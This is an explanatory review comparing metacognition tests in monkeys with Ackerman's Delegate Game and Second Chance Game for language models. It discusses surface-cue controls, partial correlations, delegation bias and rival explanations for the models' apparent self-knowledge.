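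Monkeys and apes often fail to apply what they learned in one task to another, so success is more impressive. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes a capuchin monkey that could get food past a trap but failed when the experimenters rotated the trap by 180 degrees. Because such failures are common, a failure to transfer is weak evidence about an animal's metacognition.

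A monkey that bets after answering could still rely on its own hesitation, since slow responses are more often wrong in many tasks. Having the monkey bet before it answers rules out this explanation. In *Retrospective and Prospective Metacognitive Judgments in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Morgan, Kornell and colleagues (2013) therefore had two monkeys make both kinds of bet on the same memory task. According to Subias and colleagues, the monkeys' bets tended to match their accuracy in both conditions.

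### Reward history

Associative learning, in which an animal learns links between stimuli, responses and rewards, could explain the dolphin's behavior in the experiment. The dolphin made most of its mistakes on tones just below 2,100 Hz, so it earned the fewest rewards there. It could have learned to use the left paddle for the highest tone, the right paddle for clearly lower ones and the third paddle for the range in between. Using the third paddle would then require no more self-knowledge than using the other two.

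The same objection applies to any test in which the animal can see or hear something that correlates with difficulty, such as the similarity of two pictures. Hampton calls relying on such a cue a public mechanism, because anyone who knew the animal's record with those stimuli could predict its errors just as well. A private mechanism relies on the animal's privileged access to its own mind. Hampton concluded in a 2009 review that public mechanisms could explain most, and perhaps all, of the evidence on animals up to then.

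Some experimenters responded by giving the animal all its rewards and penalties together after several trials, which makes it hard to associate a particular stimulus with a particular outcome. Others avoided training altogether. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested 120 monkeys on a single decision each. The monkeys watched a person appear to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Those that saw where the food went tended to search there, while those whose view was blocked tended to look first from a central spot that let them check both places. The monkeys had no earlier rewards in this task to learn from. The test doesn't address response competition, though, because a monkey with no preferred place to search might look around by default.

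Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, used a series of transfer tests to address the same objection. In memory tests like these, monkeys tended to decline the test more often after longer delays and when the experimenters had shown them no picture to remember. A memory test is harder to pass by reacting to the stimuli than a tone test, because the same test pictures can be easy on one trial and hard on another, depending on what the monkey remembers.

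Subias and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to its brain. The monkey still used the escape response appropriately, which it could not have done from what was on the screen alone. The test rules out external cues well, but it was done on only one animal.

Some evidence also suggests that animals don't treat the decline response as another category. Capuchin monkeys learned to sort boxes of dots as sparse, intermediate or dense. When the experimenters replaced the "intermediate" response with one for declining the trial, the capuchins hardly used it, even though errors carried a penalty. Rhesus monkeys do use a decline response, so Subias and colleagues think these monkeys are unlikely to treat it as a middle category. The comparison is imperfect because the capuchins earned rewards for correct "intermediate" responses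 but none for declining.

### Carruthers's first-order objection

Even if external cues can't explain a monkey's choices, the monkey might not be representing anything about its own mind. In 2008 the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that first-order processes could explain the animal results. These are the processes involved in doing the task, such as remembering a picture and wanting food. A second-order process represents something about how the task is going, for example that the memory of the picture is weak.

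In the betting task, the weaker a monkey's memory of the picture, the less it expects from a high-risk bet and the more attractive the sure token becomes. Its memory and its appetite for food are enough to produce the right choice. Carruthers and later co-authors also suggested that emotions could produce the same choice. A hard trial might make the monkey anxious and lead it to take the safe option, much as a person can step back from a cliff edge without thinking "I am afraid". An animal that looks into a tube before choosing may simply be curious.

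Most replies to the reward-history objection don't rule out Carruthers's explanation, because a weak memory or a feeling of anxiety can exist before the test appears, needs no trial-by-trial feedback, and can arise in a task the monkey has never seen. His explanation is also compatible with privileged access, since an observer can't see a weak memory. A monkey could therefore meet the first of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection, privileged access, but fail the second, second-order processing. They raise the same objection against language models that seem to detect changes to their internal states.

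The best reply comes from experiments, cited by Subias and colleagues, in which researchers temporarily switched off parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging whether their answers had been right, but their memory was unaffected. Disrupting the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also impaired confidence judgments but not accuracy on perceptual tasks. In one of these experiments, the monkeys used their reaction time as a cue to confidence only while that region was disrupted. This suggests that they normally had a better source of information and fell back on reaction time when they lost it.

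These results are a problem for the simplest first-order account, in which the strength of the memory directly sets the size of the bet. On that account, impaired betting should come with impaired memory. But Carruthers could propose a separate process between the two that weighs risks without representing the memory as weak. The experiments show that monkeys have a separable process for judging confidence, but they reveal less about what that process represents.

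Monkeys also make confidence errors similar to people's. In one experiment, a picture's contrast affected their confidence but not their accuracy. Subias and colleagues count this as evidence for metacognition because it shows that confidence can change independently of memory. It also shows that the monkeys' confidence depended partly on something anyone could see on the screen.

Singh and colleagues point out that people, too, can judge what they have memorised from shallow cues such as familiarity rather than from the memory itself. A test that counted only the use of purely private information as metacognition might therefore also exclude much of human metacognition.

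### The current view, and how models differ

Opinion has shifted since 2009. Hampton (2019) writes that monkeys "are sometimes metacognitive" and that some of their metacognition appears to rest on introspection. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results. But they distinguish this procedural metacognition from the ability to form concepts of one's own mental states, and note that researchers still disagree about whether the procedural kind should count as metacognition. The consensus therefore answers the objection about reward history more fully than it answers Carruthers's objection.

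Results from capuchins are hard to interpret. Some capuchins look into transparent tubes even though they can already see the contents, and in one study they looked into bent, opaque tubes where they could never have seen the food. They may monitor themselves less well than macaques, but they are also unusually tolerant of risk, which would make them reluctant to decline a test even if they knew they might fail it.

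Language models are trained on what people write about doubt and confidence, so they may express uncertainty by imitating that writing. A monkey that responds appropriately to its own uncertainty can't be copying it, because monkeys don't read. Comparative psychologists had to use paddles and icons because their subjects couldn't speak, whereas tests of language models use arbitrary responses to guard against imitation.

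The second difference is that models understand instructions. A monkey learns what an icon means over many rewarded trials, and the same trials can teach it which stimuli to avoid. An experimenter can explain the rule to a model in one sentence and give it no feedback, so rewards during the test cannot teach it which questions to avoid. However, even when a question is new to a model, its training text may have described similar questions as hard, and a monkey has no such information about a new task. Without controls for surface cues, success on a new task is therefore weaker evidence of metacognition in a model than in a monkey.

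## The Delegate Game: answering or passing the question to a teammate

In an opt-out test, a monkey can decline a trial that it would probably get wrong. Similarly, a language model in Ackerman's Delegate Game can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Two interim reports introduced the game, and a 2025 paper followed. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Much of the analysis is meant to distinguish models' use of an internal confidence signal from their use of what they learned in training about which questions people find hard.

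### One trial

Before the game, the model takes a baseline test on the same questions. The experimenter records which ones it gets right and, if the developer makes token probabilities available, the probability it assigns to each answer option.

The game prompt begins with 50 other questions from the set, each with a note of whether the teammate got it right. The teammate is fictional, so the experimenter can give it any level of accuracy. A new question with four options follows, and the model outputs a single token, either A, B, C or D to answer or another letter to delegate. The stated goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

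Suppose the teammate got 20 of the 50 questions right. If the model delegates, the team has a 0.4 chance of a correct answer. If it answers, the chance is p, the model's own probability of being right on this question. The model should delegate if p is below 0.4 and answer if p is higher. It can count the teammate's successes in the prompt, but the prompt doesn't give p.

One variation also showed the model which of the 50 questions it had supposedly got right. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, the first interim report, found that this made models much better at choosing which factual questions to answer. But when the models added explanations, they repeatedly cited their past performance, so at least part of the improvement came from the prompt. The version Ackerman presented at ICLR gives feedback only on the teammate.

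### Why there is a teammate

Varying the teammate's accuracy tests whether models understand the game. Nearly all of them delegated more often when the teammate was more accurate, so if a model delegates the wrong questions, it probably isn't because it misunderstood the letter for delegating or the goal.

The teammate is also meant to discourage imitation. The model sees how the teammate did on similar questions, and Ackerman hopes that modelling the teammate will make it rely less on the idea of difficulty it learned in training. But the teammate's record could introduce new surface cues. If the teammate happened to do well on chemistry, a model could delegate the chemistry questions without considering its own chances.

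The game doesn't reward confidence ratings. Only correct answers help the team, so a model gains nothing by appearing modest or sure of itself. But the reward is only described in the prompt, and playing doesn't change the model's weights, so habits from earlier training can persist.

In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman gives another reason to test models through actions. A model that couldn't introspect would still have to produce some reply to a question about itself, and sentences like "I can't access my internal states" are probably rare in its training data. It might therefore give an introspective-sounding reply, and researchers couldn't tell from its reports that it was unable to introspect.

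### Questions, models and controls

Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The oldest came out in February 2024 and the newest, GPT-5, in August 2025.

The study used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 500 chosen at random from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The two sets differ in subject and format, so Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, with wrong options written by Claude Opus 4. At baseline, models got on average 48% of the multiple-choice questions and about 23% of the short-answer questions right, so even a strong model had plenty of questions worth delegating to a good teammate.

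If a model delegates mostly the questions it got wrong at baseline, it may just be delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured a partial correlation, the association between two variables that remains after one removes the influence of others. With a single control variable z, the partial correlation between x and y is

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

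Here x is the decision to answer or delegate, y is whether the model was right at baseline, and z is a surface cue. The actual analysis controlled for several cues at once:

- the subject area and human difficulty rating of each GPQA question
- the topic and type of answer (such as a number or a person) of each SimpleQA question
- the length of the question and its percentage of non-alphabetic characters
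- the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer

The last control required token probabilities. Models that don't provide them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, therefore had a weaker set of controls.

### Two measures of whether decisions follow confidence

The first measure compares a model's decisions with its baseline correctness. For many models, the two had a statistically significant correlation even with surface cues controlled for, but the highest value for any model on any question set was 0.3. Correctness therefore accounted for at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in decisions that the cues left unexplained. Few models had a significant result on all four question sets. Newer models tended to score higher. Results were about the same for factual and reasoning questions.

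A model can score low on this measure even if it uses its confidence, because the confidence itself may be a poor guide to correctness. Ackerman found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately at best, with a sensitivity between 0.5 (chance) and 0.75. A model that followed such a signal exactly would still delegate many questions it could have answered correctly.

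The second measure avoids this problem by comparing decisions with baseline entropy instead. It tests whether the model delegates questions it was unsure about, regardless of whether it was right. It requires token probabilities and a fixed list of options, so the results cover only some of the models and the multiple-choice sets. Most of these models had a significant correlation on both sets. The highest was nearly 0.5, which accounts for about 25% of the remaining variation.

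A model can't use these probabilities while computing them, because they come from the final layer of the network. Ackerman proposes that a signal earlier in the network affects both the probabilities and the decision to delegate. Models seemed to do worse in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning first, but their final answers then had such low entropy that there was little variation for the delegation decisions to match.

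Some of the signal may also be lost between the baseline test and the game. When models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time. The game gave them no reason to change their answers, so their confidence may have shifted too. The pattern across models was stable, however. When Ackerman reran the game for some models with a different selection of questions, the stronger ones again did well and the weaker ones did poorly.

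The early findings depended heavily on the choice of measure. Both interim reports tested whether models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than on the whole set. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, the second interim report, found such a gain in eight of 11 models on GPQA but only two on SimpleQA. Much of this difference came from models that delegated too much or too little, or that changed correct answers to wrong ones, rather than from models being better at judging their reasoning than their memory. When the report instead correlated each decision with correctness at baseline, most models showed some metacognitive ability on all four question sets.

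### What the controls can miss

Partial correlation removes only the cues that the experimenter has listed, and only as well as the experimenter has measured them. Imagine a model that has no access to its own confidence and delegates questions that seem obscure. The numbers here are invented. Obscurity correlates at 0.6 with the model's decisions and at 0.5 with its errors, so its decisions correlate with its errors at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A perfect measure of obscurity would reduce the partial correlation to zero. But if the experimenter's measure correlates at only 0.7 with the obscurity that the model responds to, the formula gives

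(0.30 − 0.42 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.35²)) = 0.18

This model scores 0.18 without any metacognition, while the best real score was 0.3. A weak but significant correlation with correctness could therefore come from cues that the controls only partly captured.

This explanation works less well for the best entropy result. Even if obscurity correlated at 0.8 with the decisions and 0.7 with entropy, the same imperfect control would leave a partial correlation of 0.40, which is still below the best model's score. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that behavioral evidence alone is not enough to establish strong claims about introspection. In the Delegate Game, researchers cannot be certain that any list of surface cues is complete.

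### Cues that models used, including misleading ones

Surface cues often predicted a model's decisions as well as its correctness or entropy did, and sometimes better. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, the model tended to delegate the kind of question it was relatively good at.

In the first interim report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although it did about average on them. It also based its decisions partly on question length, which was unrelated to its accuracy. On GPQA, one model delegated more of the questions that people had rated difficult than of those they had rated easy, although it did equally well on both.

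These mistakes show that models don't rely on their own confidence alone. But they also make the positive results slightly more convincing, because a misleading cue pushes a model towards delegating questions it would get right. If its decisions still match its errors, something else must be outweighing that cue, perhaps an internal signal or another cue that happens to be accurate.

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* uses a second model as a judge to test for less obvious cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the same record of 50 questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including feedback on Sonnet's answers, and predicted whether Sonnet would get each new question right. Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal state, yet its judgments helped predict which questions Sonnet delegated. Sonnet's baseline correctness still predicted its decisions after controlling for Gemini's judgments and the other cues (P < 0.001).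 Grok 3's correctness no longer predicted its decisions after controlling for surface cues.

### Team accuracy and the bias against delegating

A model that uses its confidence well should help the team do better than either player could alone. Suppose the model would get 50 of 100 questions right and the teammate would get 40. The model delegates 30 questions. It would have got three of them right, and the teammate gets 12 of those 30 right. The team scores 50 − 3 + 12 = 59, nine more than if the model had answered everything.

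Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in Ackerman's study to raise team accuracy above that of the better player, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than if the better player had answered every question. The test is demanding because the model also has to estimate the teammate's accuracy and decide how sure it needs to be before answering.

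Many models got this last step wrong. Ackerman measured the bias with a score that can be written as

bias = a × t − d × (1 − t)

where t is the teammate's accuracy, a is the share of questions that the model answered despite getting them wrong at baseline, and d is the share that it delegated despite getting them right. A positive score means that the model is too reluctant to delegate. The weights make it a bigger mistake to answer wrongly when the teammate is good, and to delegate unnecessarily when the teammate is bad. The score also depends on how well calibrated the model is, so Ackerman used a second version based on token probabilities where these were available.

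According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too much. The pattern was similar in a version without a teammate, so the models had probably not just misjudged the teammate. In the later study, OpenAI's models leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most strongly. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate that had got all 50 questions right.

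Ackerman suspects that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model, gave models these "personalities". The differences between developers fit that explanation, but their models also differ in data, architecture and size. The study did not compare any model before and after post-training, so the effect on a given model remains uncertain.

A strong bias also lowers the correlations. If a model gets half of its questions wrong but delegates only 5%, its decisions correlate with its errors at only 0.23, even if it would have got every delegated question wrong. This is because it still answers the other 45% wrongly. GPT-5's weak results may therefore be due more to its reluctance to delegate than to poor access to its own confidence.

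### Comparison with self-ratings and the Pass Game

None of this shows that the Delegate Game produces fewer false positives than a simpler test. Ackerman compared it with two alternatives.

The first was the self-rating described earlier. Compared with the game decisions, it mostly followed surface cues more closely and baseline entropy less closely, as one would expect if the game discourages models from imitating human confidence.

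An unfamiliar symbol isn't enough to stop imitation, because the confidence ratings were letters too and the model still imitated. Each letter on that scale stood for a level of confidence, so the model could first work out a suitable confidence phrase and then find the matching letter. The game instead required a choice between answering and delegating, and it added a teammate, a record of 50 questions and a goal. Any of these differences could have reduced the influence of surface cues.

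The second alternative was the Pass Game, which has no teammate. The model can pass on a question or answer it, and an answer gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. If a pass scores zero and the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer when p is above 0.5.

Results in the Pass Game were broadly similar to those in the Delegate Game, but decisions depended more on perceived difficulty, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model passed on seems harder than a randomly chosen question it answered, with 0.5 meaning no relationship. The AUC was 0.07 higher in the Pass Game, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.0046). Decisions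 in the Delegate Game were somewhat more closely related to baseline entropy, with an AUC 0.036 higher than in the Pass Game, but this difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.0574).

| | Self-rating | Pass Game | Delegate Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Letter for a level of confidence | Answer or pass | Answer or delegate |
| Record of a teammate's results | No | No | Yes |
| Goal | Report confidence | Maximise own points | Maximise the team's correct answers |
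| When it pays to answer | Not applicable | p above 0.5 | p above the teammate's accuracy |

Passing and delegating are about equally arbitrary responses, so the comparison with the Pass Game is evidence for the value of the teammate, or of the record that comes with it, but provides little evidence about the value of arbitrary symbols. The teammate's accuracy also sets a different threshold for answering, which could affect how strongly decisions depend on perceived difficulty. The difference of 0.07 is modest, and perceived difficulty still influenced decisions in the Delegate Game.

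An experimenter could isolate the effect of the response symbols by changing only them and keeping the teammate, the record, the goal and the questions the same. One group of prompts might use the words "answer" and "delegate", another K and R, and a third K and R with their meanings swapped. If models relied less on surface cues with K and R than with the words, the change in symbols would explain the difference. A large difference would be surprising, though, because models can use surface cues whichever symbols they respond with.

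### Whether the letter T is arbitrary

In Ackerman's published sample outputs, Grok 3 delegates a question by outputting "T". This may well stand for "teammate", although the samples include no explanation. If so, T would be easier to remember and less arbitrary than K or R.

The letter T, a mnemonic for "teammate", is still less of a problem than a word such as "unsure". People don't express doubt by writing T, so the model can't copy it from human hedging. But T has other associations, such as "true" in true-or-false questions, which could make a model more or less likely to choose it for some kinds of question. Switching the letters so that T means "answer" and another letter means "delegate" would reveal any such effect.

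People often write about passing a question they can't answer to a colleague or an expert. A model could therefore predict that a sensible person would ask for help with an obscure question about a patch number, and then output T to pass it. Only the link between the action and the letter is new, although Ackerman describes the game as requiring "arbitrary, contextually defined actions".

### Competition between the answer letters and T

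In the standard game, the model chooses between T and the four answer letters, so it can choose T simply because no letter stands out. This would particularly affect the entropy measure, because the spread of probability over A to D would directly help determine whether the model chooses T. The study's highest correlation, nearly 0.5, is hard to explain by leftover surface cues, but this competition between tokens could therefore explain it more easily.

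A reader of *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* worried that adding T to the usual four answer letters could have strange effects, and suggested first asking the model whether it would answer or pass. Ackerman replied that this was worth trying, but that the original format was meant to make models think about what they might answer instead of judging by whether a question looked hard.

The later paper's decision-only version has the model decide first and answer afterwards, which removes this competition. Ackerman tried it with several models that had done well in the main game. Their decisions still generally correlated with baseline entropy after controlling for surface cues, though less strongly.

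Token competition is unlikely to account for the whole decrease. Ackerman suggests that the awkward two-step instructions may have confused the models. The models may also have been less likely to work out an answer before deciding. And because they were chosen for their good results in the main game, some decrease was to be expected from chance alone, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam tend to score lower when retested.

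The decision-only version rules out competition at the output, but a weak candidate answer could still make delegating more likely through processing earlier in the network, without the model representing that it is unsure. Carruthers made a similar objection about monkeys, arguing that a weak memory might make the safe option more attractive. A game that records only decisions can't easily distinguish such effects from second-order monitoring.

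### Evidence from newer models

A search of one preprint archive found no replication of the Delegate Game, although a single search could easily have missed one. Other tests have produced related evidence from newer models.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models on a text game about who knows what. The model plays a character in a room where people put objects into containers, move them, and come and go. In the self-knowledge task, the player has to name the contents of a container. If the player was in the room for the last change, it should pass. If it left while others stayed, its information may be out of date, and it should ask its teammate. The player loses half a point for asking and earns one for a correct answer.

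When models had to choose an action without writing out their reasoning first, none did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge task. Newer models did as well as humans on tasks about what other characters knew. When they could reason in writing, several recent models also reached human level on the self-knowledge task, and the best were nearly perfect.

The two games test different kinds of self-knowledge, so this result need not conflict with the Delegate Game, where models that output a single token showed some ability to seek help when they needed it. In the room game, the model has to use events in the story to infer what its character doesn't know. In the Delegate Game, it has to judge its own knowledge and reasoning. A model could have a signal of how confident it is about capital cities and still fail to work out that its character left the room too early.

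The scoring may also have contributed to the failures. Asking deducts half a point but guarantees a correct answer, for a net gain of half a point. Passing is better on average if the player thinks the contents are more than 50% likely to be unchanged, so a model that passed might have made a reasonable bet. However, the ten human players did well with the same instructions, so the intended response was clear to people.

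Moran and Whiting (2026) present a more direct challenge in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a study of verbal reports. They found no significant evidence in any domain they tested that models could put into words what they knew about themselves in particular. Mathematics looked like an exception until they found that reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before stating their confidence. A model that does this can judge its chances from its written attempt, without any inner sense of what it knows.

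Their negative result doesn't contradict the Delegate Game's positive results, since a model might be able to act on a signal it can't describe. But it makes a general ability to introspect a less likely explanation for them.

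## The Second Chance Game: avoiding an answer one cannot see

A model can do well in the Delegate Game by judging whether it would get a question right, without knowing which answer it would give. Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is meant to test whether a model can anticipate the answer it would give. Ackerman illustrates the difference with the experience of having a word on the tip of your tongue, when you feel sure (usually correctly) that you know the word but can't bring it to mind.

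This game also has a precedent in animal research. In some experiments, animals choose a tool or store food for a later need, and researchers ask whether the animals can predict their own behavior and act on that prediction now.

### The task

The Second Chance Game uses the same questions and models as the Delegate Game, and each model has already taken the baseline test. The experimenter shows the model a baseline question with the model's answer removed, tells it "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer", and repeats the question. This message is sometimes false, because the experimenter also uses it for questions the model got right. The model succeeds if it gives any answer other than its baseline answer, even a wrong one.

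The model doesn't remember the baseline test, so it has to work out what it would have answered. Ackerman compares this to retaking an old exam with a list of the questions you got wrong. You no longer remember your answers, but you can read each question, notice which answer comes to mind, and choose another if the question is on the list.

In the multiple-choice version, the letters A to D label the options as in any exam, so they are not arbitrary in the way K and R are. The rule is unusual because a model that predicts it would answer B has a reason not to output B. A model can't work out which letter to avoid by copying phrases of doubt from human writing or by judging how hard the question is.

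Earlier researchers had asked models to predict how they would answer a given question. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, one such study got a negative result, and another found that models could predict their answers after training. Ackerman's game requires no special training, and the model has to act on its prediction instead of reporting it.

### The neutral condition and the score

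Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is worded differently. To measure how often this happens, Ackerman ran a neutral condition with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The general instructions also no longer mentioned giving a new answer. The score compares the two change rates:

score = (game change rate − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

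In an invented example, a model changes 45% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral condition. Its score is (45 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 25/80, or about 0.31. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1, and one that changed equally often in both conditions would score 0.

A high score doesn't prove that a model can anticipate its answers, because a model that picked one of the four letters at random would avoid its baseline answer 75% of the time. With the same neutral rate of 20%, it would score (75 − 20) / 80, or about 0.69.

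No model did that well. Ackerman reports that models at best changed their answers half as much as they should have, a score of about 0.5. With a neutral rate of 20%, a score of 0.5 would mean changing 60% of answers. The earlier interim report put the best result at a quarter. Newer and larger models were more likely to succeed, and results did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions or between multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

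### Ruling out other strategies

Random choice could score higher than any model did, so Ackerman looked for signs of three strategies that would raise the change rate without the model predicting its own answer.

A model that chose at random would be right about 25% of the time on the questions it had got wrong at baseline. Nearly all the models did significantly better than chance on these questions, including every model that changed its answers more in the game than in the neutral condition.

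A model might instead try to avoid its baseline answer by picking an option it considers implausible, since the baseline answer was presumably one it found plausible. In that case, it should rarely switch to its second choice, the option with the second-highest probability at baseline. Even a model that switched evenly among the three remaining options would pick its second choice only a third of the time. The table gives the interim report's figures for the four models whose token probabilities were available.

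| Model | Switches to second choice, GPQA | Switches to second choice, factual questions | Change in entropy, GPQA | Change in entropy, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

All four models favoured their second choice, but GPT-4o did so only narrowly on GPQA, where the lower end of the confidence interval was 35.2%. In the later study, which covered more models, Ackerman could not rule out the implausible-option strategy for several of them.

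The third strategy is to add random noise to the decision. The second-choice check can't detect this, because noise would also favour the second choice, which needs the least noise to overtake the first. Ackerman therefore compared the entropy over the options in the game with the entropy at baseline, because added noise should raise it. In the table, entropy rose for Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash but fell for the two OpenAI models.

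However, a model could predict its own answer perfectly and still fail the noise check, so higher entropy isn't evidence against self-prediction. For example, if a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.62 bits. If it then correctly rules out the first option and keeps the others in proportion, their probabilities become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.49 bits.

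Ackerman also doubts that models can add noise on purpose, and suggests that the odd prompt with its missing answer may have confused them. But most of the models that had higher entropy in the game did not have higher entropy in the neutral condition, which used almost the same prompt.

### Which models passed

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with thinking off passed them all on GPQA, but its change rate on the factual questions was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off failed only the noise check. Even a perfect model could fail that check, so their results are better described as inconclusive than negative.

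The second-choice and noise checks need answer probabilities, so Ackerman could not apply them to GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Ackerman suspects that OpenAI's post-training explains its models' success, since even the small GPT-4o Mini passed. That training may have improved self-prediction or made the models more responsive to an instruction to choose something different.

### Success at one game and failure at the other

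GPT-4.1 passed every check in the Second Chance Game, but the interim report describes it as "curiously deficient" at delegating compared with GPT-4o. Grok 3 showed the opposite pattern. Its delegation decisions in the interim report reflected its baseline correctness on all four question sets, even with some surface cues controlled for. In the Second Chance Game, it failed the noise check on the multiple-choice questions and did not raise its change rate at all on the short-answer ones.

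Yet when Grok 3 delegated, it sometimes stated what it would have answered. On one factual question, it wrote that it would have said "Fenerbahçe Grundig", which was its baseline answer and had a probability of 0.62. On another, it named Carlos Thays, although its baseline answer was Francisco Tamburini, which had a probability of only 0.29. These statements matched the baseline answer more often when that answer had a higher probability. Ackerman takes this as a hint that attending to an internal state and using it strategically may be different abilities.

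Grok 3's remarks can be read more simply, since a model can write "I would say Fenerbahçe Grundig" just by answering the question. In the Second Chance Game, it has to arrive at that answer and then not give it, and withholding a likely response may itself be difficult. In the game about who knows what in a room, Ackerman found that models without written reasoning were particularly bad at holding back information when they should have passed. A low score in the Second Chance Game may therefore partly reflect trouble suppressing an answer that the model can anticipate.

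The mismatch between the games is also only weak evidence that they measure separate skills. OpenAI's models are reluctant to delegate, which can lower their results in the Delegate Game but has no obvious counterpart in the Second Chance Game. The same model could therefore do worse in one game than in the other even if both games measure the same skill.

### Why uncertain answers changed more often

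Ackerman argues that a person who can anticipate their own answers would repeat one only if they couldn't tell what they had said before. Even then, with four options, they would avoid their earlier answer 75% of the time by chance. Their change rate should therefore be close to 100% on questions where one answer clearly comes to mind and fall towards 75% where none does.

The models' change rates were far below 75%, and they changed their answers more often when their baseline entropy was high. The interim report had found the opposite relationship, with more uncertainty predicting fewer changes, but the later result covers more models. Ackerman concludes that, at the least, the models simulate their own behavior differently from humans. The comparison is with human intuition, because nobody had yet run the game on people.

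Some of the effect probably comes from answers that would change anyway. Answers that change in the neutral condition would often change in the game too, and these are likely to be the uncertain ones. In the invented example above, they could account for up to 20 of the 45 percentage points. A fairer test would check whether entropy predicts the additional changes that the instruction causes.

A confident model might also keep its answer because it doesn't believe the message, and it would be right not to on questions it answered correctly at baseline. The score counts this as a failure of self-prediction. Running the game with the old answer visible would help check for this, because the model would have nothing to predict. If it still repeated that answer on 40% of the questions, the reason could not be that the answer was hidden. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence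 Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used a similar comparison in a study of advice. It either left a model's first answer in the prompt or replaced it with "xx", and then let the model answer again after receiving another model's advice.

### Analysis: a model of oneself, or an instruction acting on probabilities?

Ackerman's three rival strategies do not include a simpler mechanism. The instruction to choose a different answer might lower the probability of whichever option is most likely, without the model representing that option as the answer it gave. This explanation is this report's analysis, not one of Ackerman's findings.

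Lowering the leading option's probability would explain why uncertain answers change more. Suppose the instruction divides that probability by four before the model chooses. If the options started at 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the leading option drops to 0.175 and is still the most likely. If they started at 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, it drops to 0.10 and the second choice becomes the most likely. The model would then change only some of its answers, mostly on uncertain questions and usually to the second choice, as in the experiment.

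Ackerman also tried a milder prompt that told the model its answer was incorrect but only asked it to "choose again". The stronger prompt raised change rates by 3.0 percentage points more than the milder one on GPQA and by 4.4 points more on the factual questions. The interim report treats this as evidence of strategic behavior, but a stronger instruction could simply make the model less likely to choose the leading option. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) suggests a related effect in GPT-3.5, which often replaced correct answers with incorrect ones when asked to review its answers to common-sense questions. The request itself may have biased it towards another plausible option.

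The falling entropy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is harder to explain this way. Dividing the top answer's probability by four, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, would raise the entropy in the first example from 1.36 to 1.95 bits and barely change it in the second (1.80 to 1.78). Something else would have to make these models more certain. Seeing the question twice might do that, so comparing the game with the neutral condition would be more informative than comparing it with the baseline.

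Even if this mechanism is correct, it is still a minimal form of monitoring and control, because the output depends on which candidate answer is strongest inside the model. But it could be entirely first-order, like the processes Carruthers proposed for monkeys. An instruction could suppress option B without the model representing "I would answer B".

Even if the model reasons about the hidden answer, it may not need to think about itself. It could infer that anyone who answered the question probably chose B, and avoid B for that reason. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that a student's hidden answer was wrong and asking for a different one. If the model avoided its own baseline answer as often as in the original game, its success there would not be evidence that it was thinking about itself.

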